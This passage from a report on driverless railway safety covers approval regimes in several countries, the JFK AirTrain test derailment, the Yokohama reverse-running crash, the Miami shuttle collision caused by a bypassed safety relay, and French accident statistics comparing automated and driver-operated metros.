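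German authorities are more directly involved. They examine the plans before construction and must accept the finished track, signalling and trains before use. Each operator also names an operations manager, whom the authority confirms and who is personally responsible for safe running.

In France the project submits its safety case in stages. The first file defines the system and its safety aims, the second must be approved before the main works start, and the third must be approved before passengers ride. This brings out objections while they are still cheap to resolve. The decree also makes the "globally at least equivalent" test a legal requirement.

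The Japanese ministry approves the construction plan, inspects the finished facilities and confirms that the trains meet its technical standards. It continues to supervise lines after they open. *Initiatives Enhancing Safe Operation of Japanese Railways* (Takeshima, 2025) explains that operators must report accidents and all passenger train delays of 30 minutes or more, and that the ministry can inspect operators and order improvements.

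American federal law leaves supervision of rail transit safety to state agencies, which follow the Federal Transit Administration's *State Safety Oversight* (2024), a rule in force since January 2025. The operator certifies its own line and the agency reviews the result. Whether the agency must approve the line before it opens depends largely on state rules, and California requires approval.

Any of these systems can delay an opening if the decision-maker is willing. Australia's regulator, ONRSR, had not approved the city section of Sydney's metro in the days before its planned opening on 4 August 2024, and the opening was postponed. A firefighter had reportedly received an electric shock during a safety drill. ONRSR gave its approval on a Thursday and trains ran the following Monday, about two weeks late (Visontay, 2024, *Sydney Metro City section will open on Monday after final safety approvals*).

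### Airport people movers

American airport shuttles have their own standard, ASCE 21, from the American Society of Civil Engineers. ASCE's *Automated People Mover Standards* (2021) sets minimum requirements for a fully automated system on its own guideway. Its chapters include train control, braking, emergency plans, staff training and monitoring in service. Another chapter covers "system verification and demonstration", which corresponds to the tests and trial running of a metro. An appendix recommends how a buyer should accept a finished system.

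According to the foreword to the first edition of ASCE 21 (ASCE, 1996), the standard "may be used in the safety certification process", so its use is optional. It becomes binding when a contract or state rule refers to it, and airports that buy a shuttle normally write it into the contract.

The standard also sets a minimum average time between dangerous events. The Advanced Transit Association, which promotes networks of small automatic vehicles, objects that counting operating hours treats systems of different sizes unfairly. If the limit were one event in 100,000 hours for the whole system, each vehicle would have to average 200,000 hours between events in a two-vehicle shuttle, and a billion hours in a network of 10,000 vehicles. The association adds that a limit this strict could reduce capacity and push people onto the roads, which are more dangerous. The objection is reasonable for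 comparing the risk to each passenger, but a city may also care how often its whole network has an accident, and a system-wide limit reflects that.

US federal transit law does not count a shuttle within an airport as public transportation, so the federal rule on state oversight does not necessarily apply to it. Aviation regulators focus on runways and aircraft. Unless the state steps in, the airport authority that buys and owns the shuttle can also be the only body that approves it.

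California's Public Utilities Commission, which supervised BART, also reviews the people mover at Sacramento's airport every three years. The commission's *Resolution ST-212* (2018) approved a safety certification plan for the 2.25-mile line at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) years before any train ran. The airport had to revise its first version after comments from the commission's staff. The contractors do most of the certification work, but the airport is responsible for it. At the end, the airport submits a report verifying that the project has met its safety requirements, and the line may carry passengers only after the commission's safety director approves the report by letter.

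The LAX line was due to open in 2023. In April 2026 it was in a 60-day test window, and volunteer riders and regulators' approval were still to come (Fox 11 Los Angeles, *LAX People Mover*, 2026). It has to run for 30 days without interruption or significant problems before passengers board (ABC7 Los Angeles, *LAX Automated People Mover to start running without passengers*). The demonstration tests were still unfinished on 3 December, when the airport and its contractor agreed to pause their lawsuits and extend a deadline in the project's financing (*Deal Seeks to Advance Delayed LAX People Mover*, 2026). The testing deadline moved from 8 December to 6 February 2027, and there is no opening date (Paoletto, *Can LAX's Delayed Airport Train Be Ready for the Super Bowl?*, 2026).

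Such deadlines put pressure on testing, as the Office of Technology Assessment feared in 1976. Here the state's approval does not depend on the financing, so the contractor cannot meet the deadline by persuading the airport alone.

### The JFK derailment, 2002

New York had no such outside check when it built the AirTrain, an 8.1-mile driverless line at John F. Kennedy airport. The line received no federal or state money, so neither government supervised its safety, and the state's transit safety board had no jurisdiction. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey owned the line, and Bombardier supplied the trains and ran the tests.

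On 27 September 2002 Bombardier was setting the trip limits for circuit breakers in the power supply, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Railroad Accident Brief* (2003). The test required two trains to accelerate at the same moment, reach the maximum authorised speed and stop, all within about 30 seconds. To simulate the weight of passengers, staff put concrete slabs weighing about a ton each in two of the three cars of train 121. The slabs lay loose on sheets of plywood.

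The testers chose to drive the trains manually and disconnected the governor that limited manual trains to 15 mph. The two operators normally moved trains around the yard. Neither had driven on the main line, and their training had not covered speeds above 15 mph. The test supervisor had wanted more experienced people and had planned to ride on train 121, but stayed on the platform when its doors malfunctioned.

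The test should have stopped after the first run, in which Train 121 reached 54 mph and went past its limits, and the supervisor had to ask over the radio where it was. The written procedure called for an engineer to give commands to slow down and stop, but the engineer gave neither. When the operator mentioned having exceeded 50 mph, the supervisor told him to keep to the speeds for the guideway, and they went ahead with a second run.

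This time the train was going 44 mph at the end of the 30 seconds and kept accelerating. More than 1,500 feet past its stopping point, it entered a curve designed for 25 mph at about 58 mph. The sideways force in a curve grows with the square of the speed, so it was more than five times the force at 25 mph. The train derailed, and the slabs slid forward and crushed the operator, Kelvin DeBourgh, against the console. He was 23 and the only person on board.

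The NTSB gave two probable causes. The operator failed, for unknown reasons, to control his speed and stop at the right place, and Bombardier failed to make sure that the trains followed the test plan. The loose load made the outcome worse. The Port Authority's inquiry put more weight on poor training and communication. Robin, reporting the inquiry's findings for Newsday in April 2003, adds that technicians had disabled the computer system that showed where the train was.

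The automatic system was not driving, so the accident provides little evidence about driverless running, but it does show that a test can be more dangerous than the service it prepares for. The engineers had removed the speed limiter and the tracking, and relied on a driver on a railway designed to run without one. Britain's current guidance allows tests of unattended trains near track workers only in a restricted mode, but that rule would not have protected the person on board.

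No outside authority could withhold approval, so the Port Authority itself decided to halt testing and postpone the opening. Tests resumed the following April. By then the Port Authority had set up an oversight board to check that the line followed safety procedures and industry standards. Bombardier had hired a training coordinator, introduced recertification for its staff and appointed a testing manager who had recently opened another line. The AirTrain began carrying passengers in December 2003. The board was an improvement, but it was less independent than a state regulator because the Port Authority, the line's owner, had created it.

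### Converting a line that is still running

A new line can stay closed to passengers until its tests are over, but on a working line, tests have to fit into the few hours at night when trains stop. Driverless trains may also have to share the track for a time with trains that have drivers.

Driverless trains cannot easily share a line with trains that have drivers. An older train may not report its position by radio, so the control system has to find it with track circuits or axle counters and keep the whole section around it clear. Its driver might pass a red signal into track that the control system has assigned to a driverless train, so the old signals and the equipment that stops a train at red have to work with the new system. Platform doors or sensors must recognise both kinds of train. The British guidance also requires that controllers can see clearly when unattended running is active,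 and that a physical barrier separates the two kinds of train in depots.

Nuremberg was the first city to run driverless trains and trains with drivers together in regular service. Its driverless U3 opened on 14 June 2008, about two years later than planned, and shared the city-centre tunnel with the U2, whose trains still had drivers. The platform sensors worked with both kinds of train. The operator replaced the U2's trains in stages, and the whole line was driverless from 2 January 2010.

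Paris converted Line 1, its oldest metro line and one of its busiest, without a long closure. Workers fitted platform doors at its stations from 2009 to 2011, while drivers still ran every train. This gave the operator time to fix problems with the doors before it depended on them. The first driverless trains carried passengers on 3 November 2011, and the last train with a driver left the line in December 2012. Over those 13 months, each new train replaced one with a driver, so a fault in the new trains would have affected only part of the service. Line 4 made the same gradual change between September 2022 and about the end of 2023.

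Sydney avoided mixed running by closing the Bankstown line for 25 months. Engineers could work and test around the clock, and the control system never had to handle an old train, but passengers had to travel some other way. Such a closure would be far harder to accept on the busiest line in Paris.

### Where other conversions stand

Glasgow is probably closest to being able to run an old line unattended. New trains entered service on its Subway in December 2023, with drivers. The upgrade also includes new signalling, a new control centre and platform-edge barriers, according to the Office of Rail and Road. Before running trains unattended, the operator would still have to pass the British comparison with human drivers. The Subway's layout helps, because it is a closed loop in tunnel with no passenger branches.

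Vienna has decided to run its lines U1 to U5 unattended by 2050, according to Senk. The U5 is a new line, so the operator can gain experience there before it converts the others.

Washington is at a much earlier stage. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the plan for the Red Line still faced financial and technical obstacles. Operators there still watch the track and the doors, so the project needs another way to do both, and a way to introduce the changes on a line that runs every day. It would also have to satisfy the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission.

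## Accidents after opening: new trains, repairs and what regulators changed

Permission to open covers the railway as it was when the assessor examined it. Over the following decades, the operator will replace trains, update software, hire new maintenance contractors and make temporary repairs. Any of these changes can remove something the safety case relied on. This happened in Yokohama with a new fleet and at Miami's airport with a short piece of wire.

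### The train that left in the wrong direction

The Kanazawa Seaside Line, a 10.8 km people mover in Yokohama, had run unattended for 25 years when a train crashed at its Shin-Sugita terminus on 1 June 2019. The five-car train, due to leave at 20:15, set off in the wrong direction, covered 24.5 metres in about eight seconds and hit the buffer at the end of the track at 25 km/h. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021), the collision injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

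The buffer had a hydraulic damper with a one-metre stroke, designed to stop a braking train arriving at up to 10 km/h. A train's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so at 25 km/h this one had 6.25 times the energy the buffer was designed for. The train was not braking, and its motors kept pulling for about 0.4 seconds after the impact. Its speed fell almost to zero within 0.8 seconds of the collision, a deceleration about eight times that of an emergency stop at 1.0 m/s². The emergency brake came on only because the shock forced a side door open.

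Before a train can leave a terminus, its equipment has to switch direction. On this line that took four steps:

1. Equipment at the station sent the train a command to run outbound.
2. Equipment on the train put 100 volts on one wire to select the leading cab, and on another to give the motor controllers their direction. There was one direction wire for outbound trips and one for inbound trips.
3. The train sent its direction back to the station, where equipment compared it with the command.
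4. If the two matched and the doors were closed, the station sent the command to leave. The motor controllers then received the order to apply power, on yet another wire.

That evening the outbound direction wire had broken, so the motor controllers received no voltage on either direction wire. Their specification required them to keep the previous direction in that case. The train had arrived inbound, so they drove it inbound, into the buffer. The check in step 3 did not catch this because the train's direction report came from the cab wire, which was intact. The station equipment therefore received "outbound", as expected, and released the train. The control centre received no alarm before departure.

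The train's recorder showed that the wire had broken about an hour earlier.

| Departure | Voltage on the direction wires | Direction stored in the controllers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:15, outbound | Outbound wire fails during the trip | Outbound | Train reaches the far terminus normally |
| 19:43, inbound | Inbound wire works | Inbound | Train runs normally |
| 20:15, outbound | None | Inbound | Train runs into the buffer |

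The stored direction therefore kept a faulty train in service. Without it, the train would probably have lost power between two stations on the 19:15 trip, and staff would have had to fetch it. That would have caused a delay, but it would have been a fail-safe response to a broken wire.

Shin-Sugita was one of only three staffed stations on the line, so employees boarded the train within three minutes. The ambulance crew had brought out the last injured passenger by 20:56. The few staff could not keep track of who had gone to hospital, and the operator later introduced cards that injured passengers can keep and use to contact it.

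### Three protections that did not act

The train had a detector that was meant to apply the emergency brake if the train moved in reverse. It compared the rotation of the wheels with the direction on the direction wires. With no voltage on either wire, it had no direction to compare against and did not apply the brake. Its manufacturer had designed it for trains that roll back a little when they start uphill, and it needed to detect movement in the wrong direction at 3 to 20 km/h for more than a second.

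A detector that treated any movement without a direction command as a fault would have prevented the collision. The train accelerated at about 0.93 m/s², so it reached 3 km/h after about 0.9 seconds. If the detector had then taken one second to respond and the brakes another 1.5 seconds to take effect, with the motors still pulling throughout, and the train had then braked at 1.0 m/s², it would have stopped after about 10 metres, less than halfway to the buffer.

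The station also had overrun protection, a section just before the buffer where train protection stops trains that go too fast. The equipment located a train by an antenna in its leading car, which on an arriving train is the car nearest the buffer. Once the train had switched to outbound, the active antenna was at the other end, 24,586 mm from the protected section. The last car hit the buffer after the train had moved 24,500 mm. The antenna entered the section 86 mm later, and the equipment then needed half a second to recognise the new signal.

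A circuit breaker could also have revealed the fault. When the damaged wire touched the steel body of the train, about 65 amps flowed through a breaker rated at 15 amps, but only for 0.27 seconds, too short to trip it. The breaker had a high rating because it also supplied the motor controllers. The Board calculated that a separate 5-amp breaker for the direction wires would very probably have tripped, and the emergency brake would then have kept the train from running.

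### How the wire broke

About 340 wires and cables came up through the floor of the first car and passed through a cramped equipment space. The bundle containing the outbound wire rested on the upper edge of a stainless steel plate 1.5 mm thick. A laser had cut the edge almost square, and nobody had fitted a protective strip. The wire's insulation was 0.4 mm thick. The builder had chosen wire about 20% lighter than standard because rubber-tyred trains on a viaduct have to be light. An industry standard included a warning that such wire needs extra care.

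The workers could not see the plate behind the wire bundle. The final inspection checked that current flowed through the wires but did not check their position. The train then ran 522,000 km in about six years while vibration wore the insulation away. The operator's monthly inspection, 11 days before the accident, recorded the wiring as good. To test each wire separately, inspectors would have had to undo many connections, which might have caused new faults.

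The Board had specialists vibrate the same type of wire against a copy of the plate's edge. Within 14 days the insulation had lost more than 10% of its thickness. A protective strip on the edge did not reduce the maximum depth of the damage. Better wiring makes a break less likely, but a train with hundreds of wires will eventually have one, so its equipment has to respond safely to a broken wire.

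### Two proven designs that did not fit together

The line's older 1000 series trains would not have run backwards, and neither would an ordinary Japanese train with a driver, even one with the same type of motor controller.

| Train | Can the order to apply power arrive without a direction? | Do the controllers store the last direction? | What happens if the direction wire breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
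| Ordinary train with this type of controller | No | Yes | The motors do not start |
| 1000 series | Yes | No | The motors do not start |
| 2000 series, in service from 2011 | Yes | Yes | The motors drive in the previous direction |

On an ordinary train, the order to apply power normally passes through the direction circuit, so a broken direction wire blocks the power order too. The 1000 series used separate wires, but its controllers could not start the motors without a direction. The builder of the 2000 series took the direction circuit from the 1000 series and the motor controller from ordinary railways. Each had a good record where it was already used, but combining them removed both safeguards.

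The new trains did not need the stored direction, because one of the two direction wires was always live while they ran. In *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse*, Ishida and Yamamoto (2022), who both worked on railway accidents at the Safety Board, trace the fundamental cause to a control system that followed the design of earlier trains with drivers. A driver would have felt the train move the wrong way.

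The designers had originally planned to report the train's direction from the direction wires, which would have exposed the break in step 3. They changed this because a train that stopped slightly too far along a platform could move back automatically. During that move the direction wires switched over but the cab wire did not, so the reported direction would have disagreed with the station's command and caused an error. Reading the cab wire instead, as the 1000 series did, avoided this error but meant that the check could not detect a broken direction wire.

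A comparison by Japan's transport ministry shows that the old trains' reverse detector would not have worked with a broken direction wire either. The old trains were safe from this fault only because their motor controllers lacked a feature, and nobody had recorded its absence as a safeguard the next fleet would need. The line's 17 years of unattended running before the new trains arrived therefore provided no evidence about them.

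### Nobody was responsible for the whole train

Between December 2008 and July 2010, the operator, the train builder and the equipment suppliers held 32 design reviews and 31 coordination meetings. They considered broken wires in part of the control circuits but not in the direction circuit. The builder's design examination recorded no findings on safety. In December 2009, two months after the operator applied, the governor of Kanagawa Prefecture approved the change of trains under the Tramways Act.

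The operator had never replaced its trains before and had few engineers of its own, so its contract put the builder in charge of the design. The builder had never designed a train of this kind. It thought its job was to fit the components together and that each supplier was responsible for the safety of its own equipment. It told the investigators that it could not know every function of the automatic driving equipment or all the data passed between devices, and that suppliers kept some details secret.

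The companies also understood individual parts differently. The builder thought the motor controller used the stored direction only for braking. The supplier had designed it to use that direction for driving too, and assumed that the order to apply power would arrive only after another circuit had confirmed the direction. The builder relied on the reverse detector as the backup if a train moved the wrong way for any reason, but the detector's maker considered it an accessory, not part of train protection.

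The motor controller's specification stated that the controller would keep its previous direction if both wires were dead, but not what would happen if the order to apply power then arrived. The builder received the specifications at the end of the design work, with no explanation of their unusual features, and asked no questions about them.

The Board found that Japanese builders had rarely carried out systematic hazard analysis for domestic trains, although some foreign customers required it. The builders relied mainly on designers' experience and on parts with a good record. A fault tree that began with a train running backwards would probably have led engineers to the direction wires, and STPA could have too.

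### What the Board recommended

The Board recommended that the transport ministry instruct operators and manufacturers throughout Japan to add three stages to the design of any new or modified driverless system. Before design begins, the companies should agree who is responsible for the whole system, who does what, and what each regards as a normal specification. They should then use systematic analysis to work out the safety requirements for every fault they can foresee. After the design is finished, they should check that the complete system meets those requirements.

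These stages resemble the start of the European process, but a recommendation to give instructions is weaker than a rule. The Board therefore also asked the ministry to consider making the stages a formal requirement. The ministry's response in March 2021 was to interview train builders about how responsibilities and safety checks at Yokohama had differed from those elsewhere, and then to consider what future unattended systems would need. It did not commit to a rule.

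In September 2019 the ministry presented the Yokohama findings to its group studying driverless trains for ordinary lines with level crossings. The group's conclusions, published three years later, started from the principle that such trains must be at least as safe as the service they replace. This is hard to judge, as in Yokohama, where the new trains looked like a straightforward replacement for the old ones.

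The operator made four changes to the 2000 series:

- A train can leave only if one of its direction wires is live, and it now reports its direction to the station from those wires.
- The motor controllers apply power only when exactly one direction wire is live.
- Train protection applies the emergency brake if the train moves while both wires are dead.
- Trains no longer move back automatically after overshooting a platform, so staff correct their position by hand.

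Any one of the first three changes would probably have prevented the collision. The fourth removed the feature that had led the designers to take a signal from the wrong wire, but it required some extra manual driving. The Railway Technical Research Institute, an independent research body, judged the changes effective. The operator analysed the hazards of the 2000 series' automatic driving system and found no other safety problem. The train builder added the position and protection of wires to its checklists and began photographing wiring as a formal record.

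### The ministry's comparison of unattended lines

Thirteen days after the accident, the ministry met with researchers and the seven operators of automated lines to find out whether it could happen elsewhere. The six operators not involved in the accident ran the lines in Kobe and Osaka, Tokyo's Yurikamome and Nippori-Toneri Liner, Linimo near Nagoya, and the Disney Resort Line, which carries an attendant. On all of these lines, the motor controllers would not drive the train without a direction signal, and the reverse detectors worked even when the direction wire was broken.

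The six also cross-checked the direction before departure by comparing the station's command, the direction in the motor controller and the direction recognised by train protection, though the pairings varied. In its interim report of July 2019, the ministry confirmed that a mismatch would keep the train from moving. Yokohama had not compared the station's command with the direction that reached its motor controllers.

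The review then looked for other ways the same accident could happen. At the second meeting, Yokohama's operator and a government research institute pointed out that a faulty relay could swap the two direction signals. Both would then look valid, so a controller that only checked for a missing signal would not detect the fault. By the third meeting, the other operators had shown that their cross-checks or other protections also covered this fault. Until then, they watched departures from terminals more closely.

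The ministry also asked the group to analyse another serious hazard, a train whose brakes do not work. This was sensible, because a review limited to reverse running would have protected the lines only against the accident that had just happened. But the operators carried out the group's comparison of designs themselves, with outside experts present, so it is good evidence on the direction circuits and much weaker evidence on anything else.

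### Osaka, 1993, and the return of attendants

Japan had an earlier brake failure on 5 October 1993, when a train on Osaka's Nanko Port Town Line failed to stop at the Suminoekoen terminus and hit the buffer, injuring more than 200 people. The line had been running unattended for two years. Accounts usually attribute the accident to a relay that did not pass on the command to brake. Japan had no permanent railway accident investigator until 2001, and the cause is less well documented than that of the Yokohama accident.

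The line reopened the following month with automatic trains and an attendant on each, according to the ministry's records. The attendants stayed for more than six years, until February 2000. Yokohama's line reopened three days after its accident, with drivers running the trains by hand under automatic protection. By the end of August 2019 it was testing automatic running again.

The two operators faced different problems, which may explain much of the gap. In Yokohama, investigators found the broken wire within days and reproduced the reverse running on another train. The remedy was already in use on six other lines. When the cause is less certain, an operator has more reason to keep someone on board who can react to an unidentified fault.

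An attendant can help only when within reach of the emergency brake. At Shin-Sugita, the brakes would have had to take effect within about five seconds of the train starting to move. An attendant standing at the controls could have managed that, but one helping a passenger in another car probably could not. Attendants therefore reduce some risks while engineers look for the fault, but the fault still has to be repaired.

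### Miami, 2008: the wire that kept a train in service

Two three-car shuttles, each on its own track, connected the parts of Concourse E at Miami's airport. They had run without drivers since 1980 and carried about 9,000 passengers a day on a trip of about a minute. On 28 November 2008 the south train entered the main station at about 20 mph without slowing and hit the terminal wall. The NTSB's *Miami International Airport, Automated People Mover Train Collision with Passenger Terminal Wall* (2011) reports that five passengers and a maintenance technician on board were injured, one passenger seriously, and that a person on the platform also needed medical care.

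The train normally stopped with the help of a wire antenna along the last 575 feet of track. The antenna's two wires crossed every foot, and equipment in the train's driving layer counted the crossings to work out the remaining distance. That day a crystal in the counting circuit failed, so the train could not calculate when to slow down. A faulty crystal oscillator had also caused an overrun at Fremont in 1972.

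A separate safety system was meant to catch this. Sensors on the train detected metal markers before the stopping place, and the system calculated the train's speed from the time between them. If the train was too fast, a relay lost its current and the emergency brake came on. The relay was fail-safe, like the spring-applied brake.

A week earlier, a technician had connected two terminals in the control compartment with a jumper wire, "to put train back in service", according to the maintenance log. The wire supplied the relay's coil directly, so the relay stayed energised whatever the sensors detected. The fail-safe design depended on a fault cutting the current, and with the wire in place a fault could no longer do so.

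The NTSB later tested the relay and found that it worked. In a test without a jumper wire, the emergency brake on the undamaged north train stopped it from full speed in just over 83 feet. The NTSB concluded that the backup would have prevented the collision if it had not been bypassed.

### Why the wire stayed in place

The south train had been losing power and stopping between stations for weeks. Technicians took turns riding it to restart it quickly, which is why one was on board. Its electric braking had also failed, so the friction brakes did all the braking and overheated. Staff let them cool after each run.

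The site manager, the shift leader and the technicians all knew about the jumper wire. The shift leader said that the manager had ordered it. The manager said that he had forbidden its use with passengers on board, but none of the technicians knew of such an order. One technician studied the circuit diagrams, realised that the wire bypassed the safety relay and told the shift leader, who told him to leave it so that the train could keep running.

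The maintenance company, Johnson Controls, had no written rules on bypassing safety equipment. It had taken over maintenance ten months earlier from Bombardier, whose predecessors had built the shuttle. Bombardier had refused to extend its contract without new limits on its liability, because the trains were past their design life. The two companies' staff never worked side by side, although three of Johnson Controls' nine technicians had worked on the system for Bombardier.

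Some of the neglect began before the new contract. The manufacturer recommended testing the safety relays every four years, but the tag on this one showed that it was last tested in December 2001. Johnson Controls' technicians had also avoided emergency brake tests because they worried about straining the trains' ageing frames. The manuals that Bombardier had handed over included the brake test procedures.

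Testing matters because a backup can fail without anyone noticing. If a relay of this kind developed a hidden dangerous fault once in a million hours on average, it would be out of order about 1.75% of the time with a test every four years (35,000 hours), and about 3% with a test every seven years. If the normal stopping equipment failed once in ten years, a train would hit the wall about once in 570 years with the shorter interval and once in 330 years with the longer one. With the jumper wire in place, the relay was out of order all the time, so the next failure of the normal equipment was certain to cause an overrun.

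The airport's owner, Miami-Dade County, was responsible for supervising the contractor through its aviation department. The contract required the contractor to take a train out of service if a fault significantly reduced safety, and to run only one train until the repair was complete. Department managers apparently did not know that the backup had been bypassed, and had not checked whether anyone was testing the brakes and relays.

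No state or federal agency was overseeing the shuttle's safety either. Florida's transport department asked the county for a safety plan in 1987, but the county refused, arguing that the shuttle was older than the state law on such plans. The NTSB found no record that the state raised the matter again. Federal rules on state oversight did not apply because the shuttle had no federal transit funding.

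### Controlling changes and bypasses

At both places, people made a change for a practical reason without working out what else depended on the part they were changing. Change control is the procedure for working that out. Someone describes the change, identifies the safety functions it could affect, repeats the relevant analysis and tests, and has another person approve the result before passengers ride. The operator then updates the hazard log and the safety case. Maintenance staff need a version of this procedure short enough to use while repairing a train at night.

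| Change | Check before it takes effect | What the check could have found |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement trains | Repeat the hazard analysis for the complete train, including each control wire breaking | In Yokohama, that the motors would start without a direction signal |
| A component from another kind of railway | Ask its supplier what it assumes about the equipment around it | In Yokohama, that the motor controller relied on a direction check elsewhere |
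| A jumper wire used to find a fault | Identify what the circuit protects, and keep passengers off until the wire is gone | In Miami, that the wire disabled the backup for stopping |
| A new maintenance contractor | Compare its schedule with the manufacturer's | In Miami, overdue relay tests and missing brake tests |

After Miami, the NTSB recommended that Johnson Controls prohibit the deactivation of safety-critical systems on trains in passenger service. In a statement joined by the other four members, NTSB vice chairman Christopher Hart wrote that deactivation may sometimes be necessary for safety. For example, if a faulty door sensor held a train in a smoky tunnel, overriding it could be the safer choice. Hart suggested that the procedure for deactivating a system might require permission from a manager at an appropriate level.

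Requiring permission for a bypass might not have helped at Miami if the site manager ordered the wire, as the shift leader said. A manager responsible for keeping trains running is badly placed to judge such a request. It is safer for someone outside the maintenance team to decide, with a time limit on each bypass and a check afterwards that staff have removed it. The equipment can also help, for instance by limiting a train to walking pace while a safety function is off, which would at least have slowed the Sydney train that ran with a door open in 2025.

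Yokohama needed a different remedy, because no mechanic made a mistake on the day and the operator's inspections could hardly have found the worn wire. Only a better analysis of the new trains before they entered service in 2011 could have removed the danger. In Britain, new trains are independently verified at this stage, but the reviewer still has to ask what happens when a wire breaks.

### Sharing what went wrong

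The Japanese ministry notified railway and tram operators nationwide the day after the Yokohama accident. On the third day it told the six other unattended operators to watch trains closely at terminals, and on 6 June it brought all seven together. The Board released its first facts on 14 June, long before it could explain why nobody had noticed the design error. It published an interim report in February 2020 to help prevent similar accidents. The final report came a year later, so an operator that waited for it would have run trains for 20 months without knowing whether they had the same fault.

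Meetings after an accident come too late to prevent it, however. Kobe was already using the safe design for a direction circuit in 1982, and five other lines used it before 2019, but nothing required those operators to describe it to a builder working on its first train of this kind. Ishida and Yamamoto call the accident a warning for the design of such systems around the world, but an engineer abroad has to know of their paper or the Board's report to benefit from it. If operators also exchanged their hazard logs, or at least lists of the faults their trains can withstand, a new buyer could include those faults in its specification.

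American airports lacked even the basis for such an exchange. After the Miami accident, the NTSB asked the federal transport department and the states to identify every system of this type, and asked each state to obtain the power to supervise all those within its borders, however they were funded and whenever they opened. It had found systems outside state supervision, or with no known regulator, in at least 22 states besides Florida. New York State's safety board was by then supervising the AirTrain, which had no outside supervisor when its test train derailed in 2002. The shuttles at Atlanta, Chicago O'Hare, Dallas/Fort Worth, Newark and Seattle-Tacoma were still listed as unregulated.

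## What the accident record shows

The accidents described so far show how driverless railways fail, but not how often, or whether railways with drivers do better. UITP, the operators' association, claimed "no fatalities in over 35 years" for fully automated metros in *The Benefits of Full Metro Automation* (2019). It also called such lines safer "by definition", because nobody on them can pass a red signal or drive too fast.

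*SkyTrain's Mounting Death Toll* (Mackin, 2008) used coroners' records to count at least 54 deaths on the tracks and platforms of Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain, ten of them accidental and the rest suicides. By late 2023 the total since 1987 was 109, including about 16 accidents, according to theBreaker.news.

UITP did not define "fatality". Its claim can be true only if it excludes people who fall or jump from platforms and counts only deaths from collisions, derailments and similar accidents to the train itself. None of the accidents described so far killed a passenger in that way on a driverless line in service.

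### Which deaths count

Including suicides can make a death count several times higher. In France, 21 people died by suicide on metros and the Paris regional express railway (RER) in 2024, and four died in accidents. The French regulator reports the two separately. Since its report for 2023, British Columbia's regulator, Technical Safety BC, has included every death from contact with a train, whether or not the person intended it, so its totals cannot be compared with the French accident figures.

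American figures have the same problem, and the numbers on driverless lines are tiny. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-32*, which leaves out suicides, lists 470 deaths on metros from 1990 to 2004 and two on automated guideways, the category that covers people movers. *Table 2-33a*, which covers all reported incidents, lists 1,167 and four deaths for the same years. These counts don't show that automation was safer, because metro passengers also travelled much further. If they travelled 500 times as far, the two guideway deaths would amount to about double the metros' death rate for the distance travelled.

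### The French figures

France has the best data, because one regulator, STRMTG, counts accidents in the same way on driverless lines and lines with drivers. In 2024, 14 French metro lines were driverless (GoA4) and 17 had drivers. The driverless lines carried 43% of metro trips, or about 900 million, and ran 53% of train-kilometres, or about 49 million (Fasquel 2025, *Rapport annuel 2024 sur le parc, le trafic et les événements d'exploitation*). A passenger who changes lines once counts as two trips.

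From 2015 to 2024, operators reported six collisions between trains and 22 derailments on French metros and the RER. The collisions hurt nobody. The derailments injured 15 people, all in Marseille in 2018, when a train with a driver lost a part at a set of points and derailed. No such accident has seriously injured anyone since the regulator began its records in 2006. Lines with and without drivers therefore have the same recent record on accidents that could kill many people at once.

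From 2016 to 2024, 32 people died in about 21 billion trips, or 1.5 per billion, each in a separate accident at the platform edge or on the track. The count includes people who die within 30 days of an accident, but it is probably too low because operators often lose track of victims once they leave the station.

Vancouver's driverless system, SkyTrain, appears to have had a higher rate of accidental deaths than the French rate. With 16 such deaths since 1987, it would have needed more than 280 million rides a year to match the French rate, far more than it carried. The two counts differ slightly because Vancouver's includes a man who collapsed from heart disease and fell off the platform, while the French count excludes illness. The most likely reason for the gap is SkyTrain's open platforms.

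Fasquel does not break down French deaths by grade of automation, but describes four fatal accidents in 2024. All four happened on Paris lines that had drivers and no platform doors. In three, someone fell in front of an arriving train and emergency braking could not prevent the death. These accidents strongly support installing platform doors, but support removing drivers much less.

Falls on board or while getting on and off are far more common, and accounted for 403 of the 582 people hurt or killed in 2024. On rubber-tyred lines, passengers fell inside trains more often per trip when there was a driver. Limiting the comparison to these lines makes it fairer than most, because rubber-tyred trains brake differently from steel-wheeled ones. But passengers fell much less often on VAL trains, the small driverless type used in Lille and Toulouse, than on other driverless trains, so the kind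 of train may explain part of the difference.

### Why the lines are hard to compare

Fasquel warns that comparing networks by safety would be meaningless, because their trains, platforms and ways of running differ so much. Platform doors distort such comparisons the most. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reported that 85% of stations on automated lines had them. In France, every driverless line has them except Lyon's B and D, while the lines with drivers have none, apart from part of Paris Line 13. Any difference in platform accidents between the two groups would therefore mostly reflect their platforms.

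Driverless lines tend to be newer, with straighter platforms and fewer junctions, and small airport shuttles have little in common with a metro under a city centre. Many injuries have nothing to do with driving. In London, stairs and escalators are among the main places where passengers die or are seriously injured, according to Transport for London's *Rail Customer Safety Update* (2025).

Researchers working with Community of Metros, a group of operators that compare their performance, found that some lines built for GoA4 still carry attendants on every train, for example to help passengers. Accident records from these lines cannot show what happens on trains without staff.

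Published research offers little accident data. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* used data from 23 lines to study staffing, cost, capacity and reliability, but not accidents. Nuremberg's operator is very positive about the safety of its driverless trains, according to Fraunhofer's *Driverless rail vehicles*, but gives no figures.

### Lines that changed over

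Lines converted to driverless operation come closest to a fair test, since their tunnels, stations and passengers stay much the same. Between 2019 and 2024, Paris Line 4 and Lyon Line B became driverless and Rennes opened a new driverless line. Passengers on French metros and the RER happened to make almost the same number of trips in 2019 and 2024. The number of automatic lines in 2019 comes from STRMTG (2020) and the other figures from Fasquel.

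| France, metros and RER | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips (millions) | 2,602 | 2,606 |
| Fully automatic lines | 11 | 14 |
| Falls from the platform onto the track | 129 | 92 |
| Falls between train and platform | 332 | 140 |
| People struck or caught by doors | 356 | 312 |
| People dragged by a train | 12 | 14 |
| Falls on board or while boarding and leaving | 584 | 740 |
| Evacuations between stations | 144 | 184 |
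| Deaths, excluding suicides | 2 | 4 |

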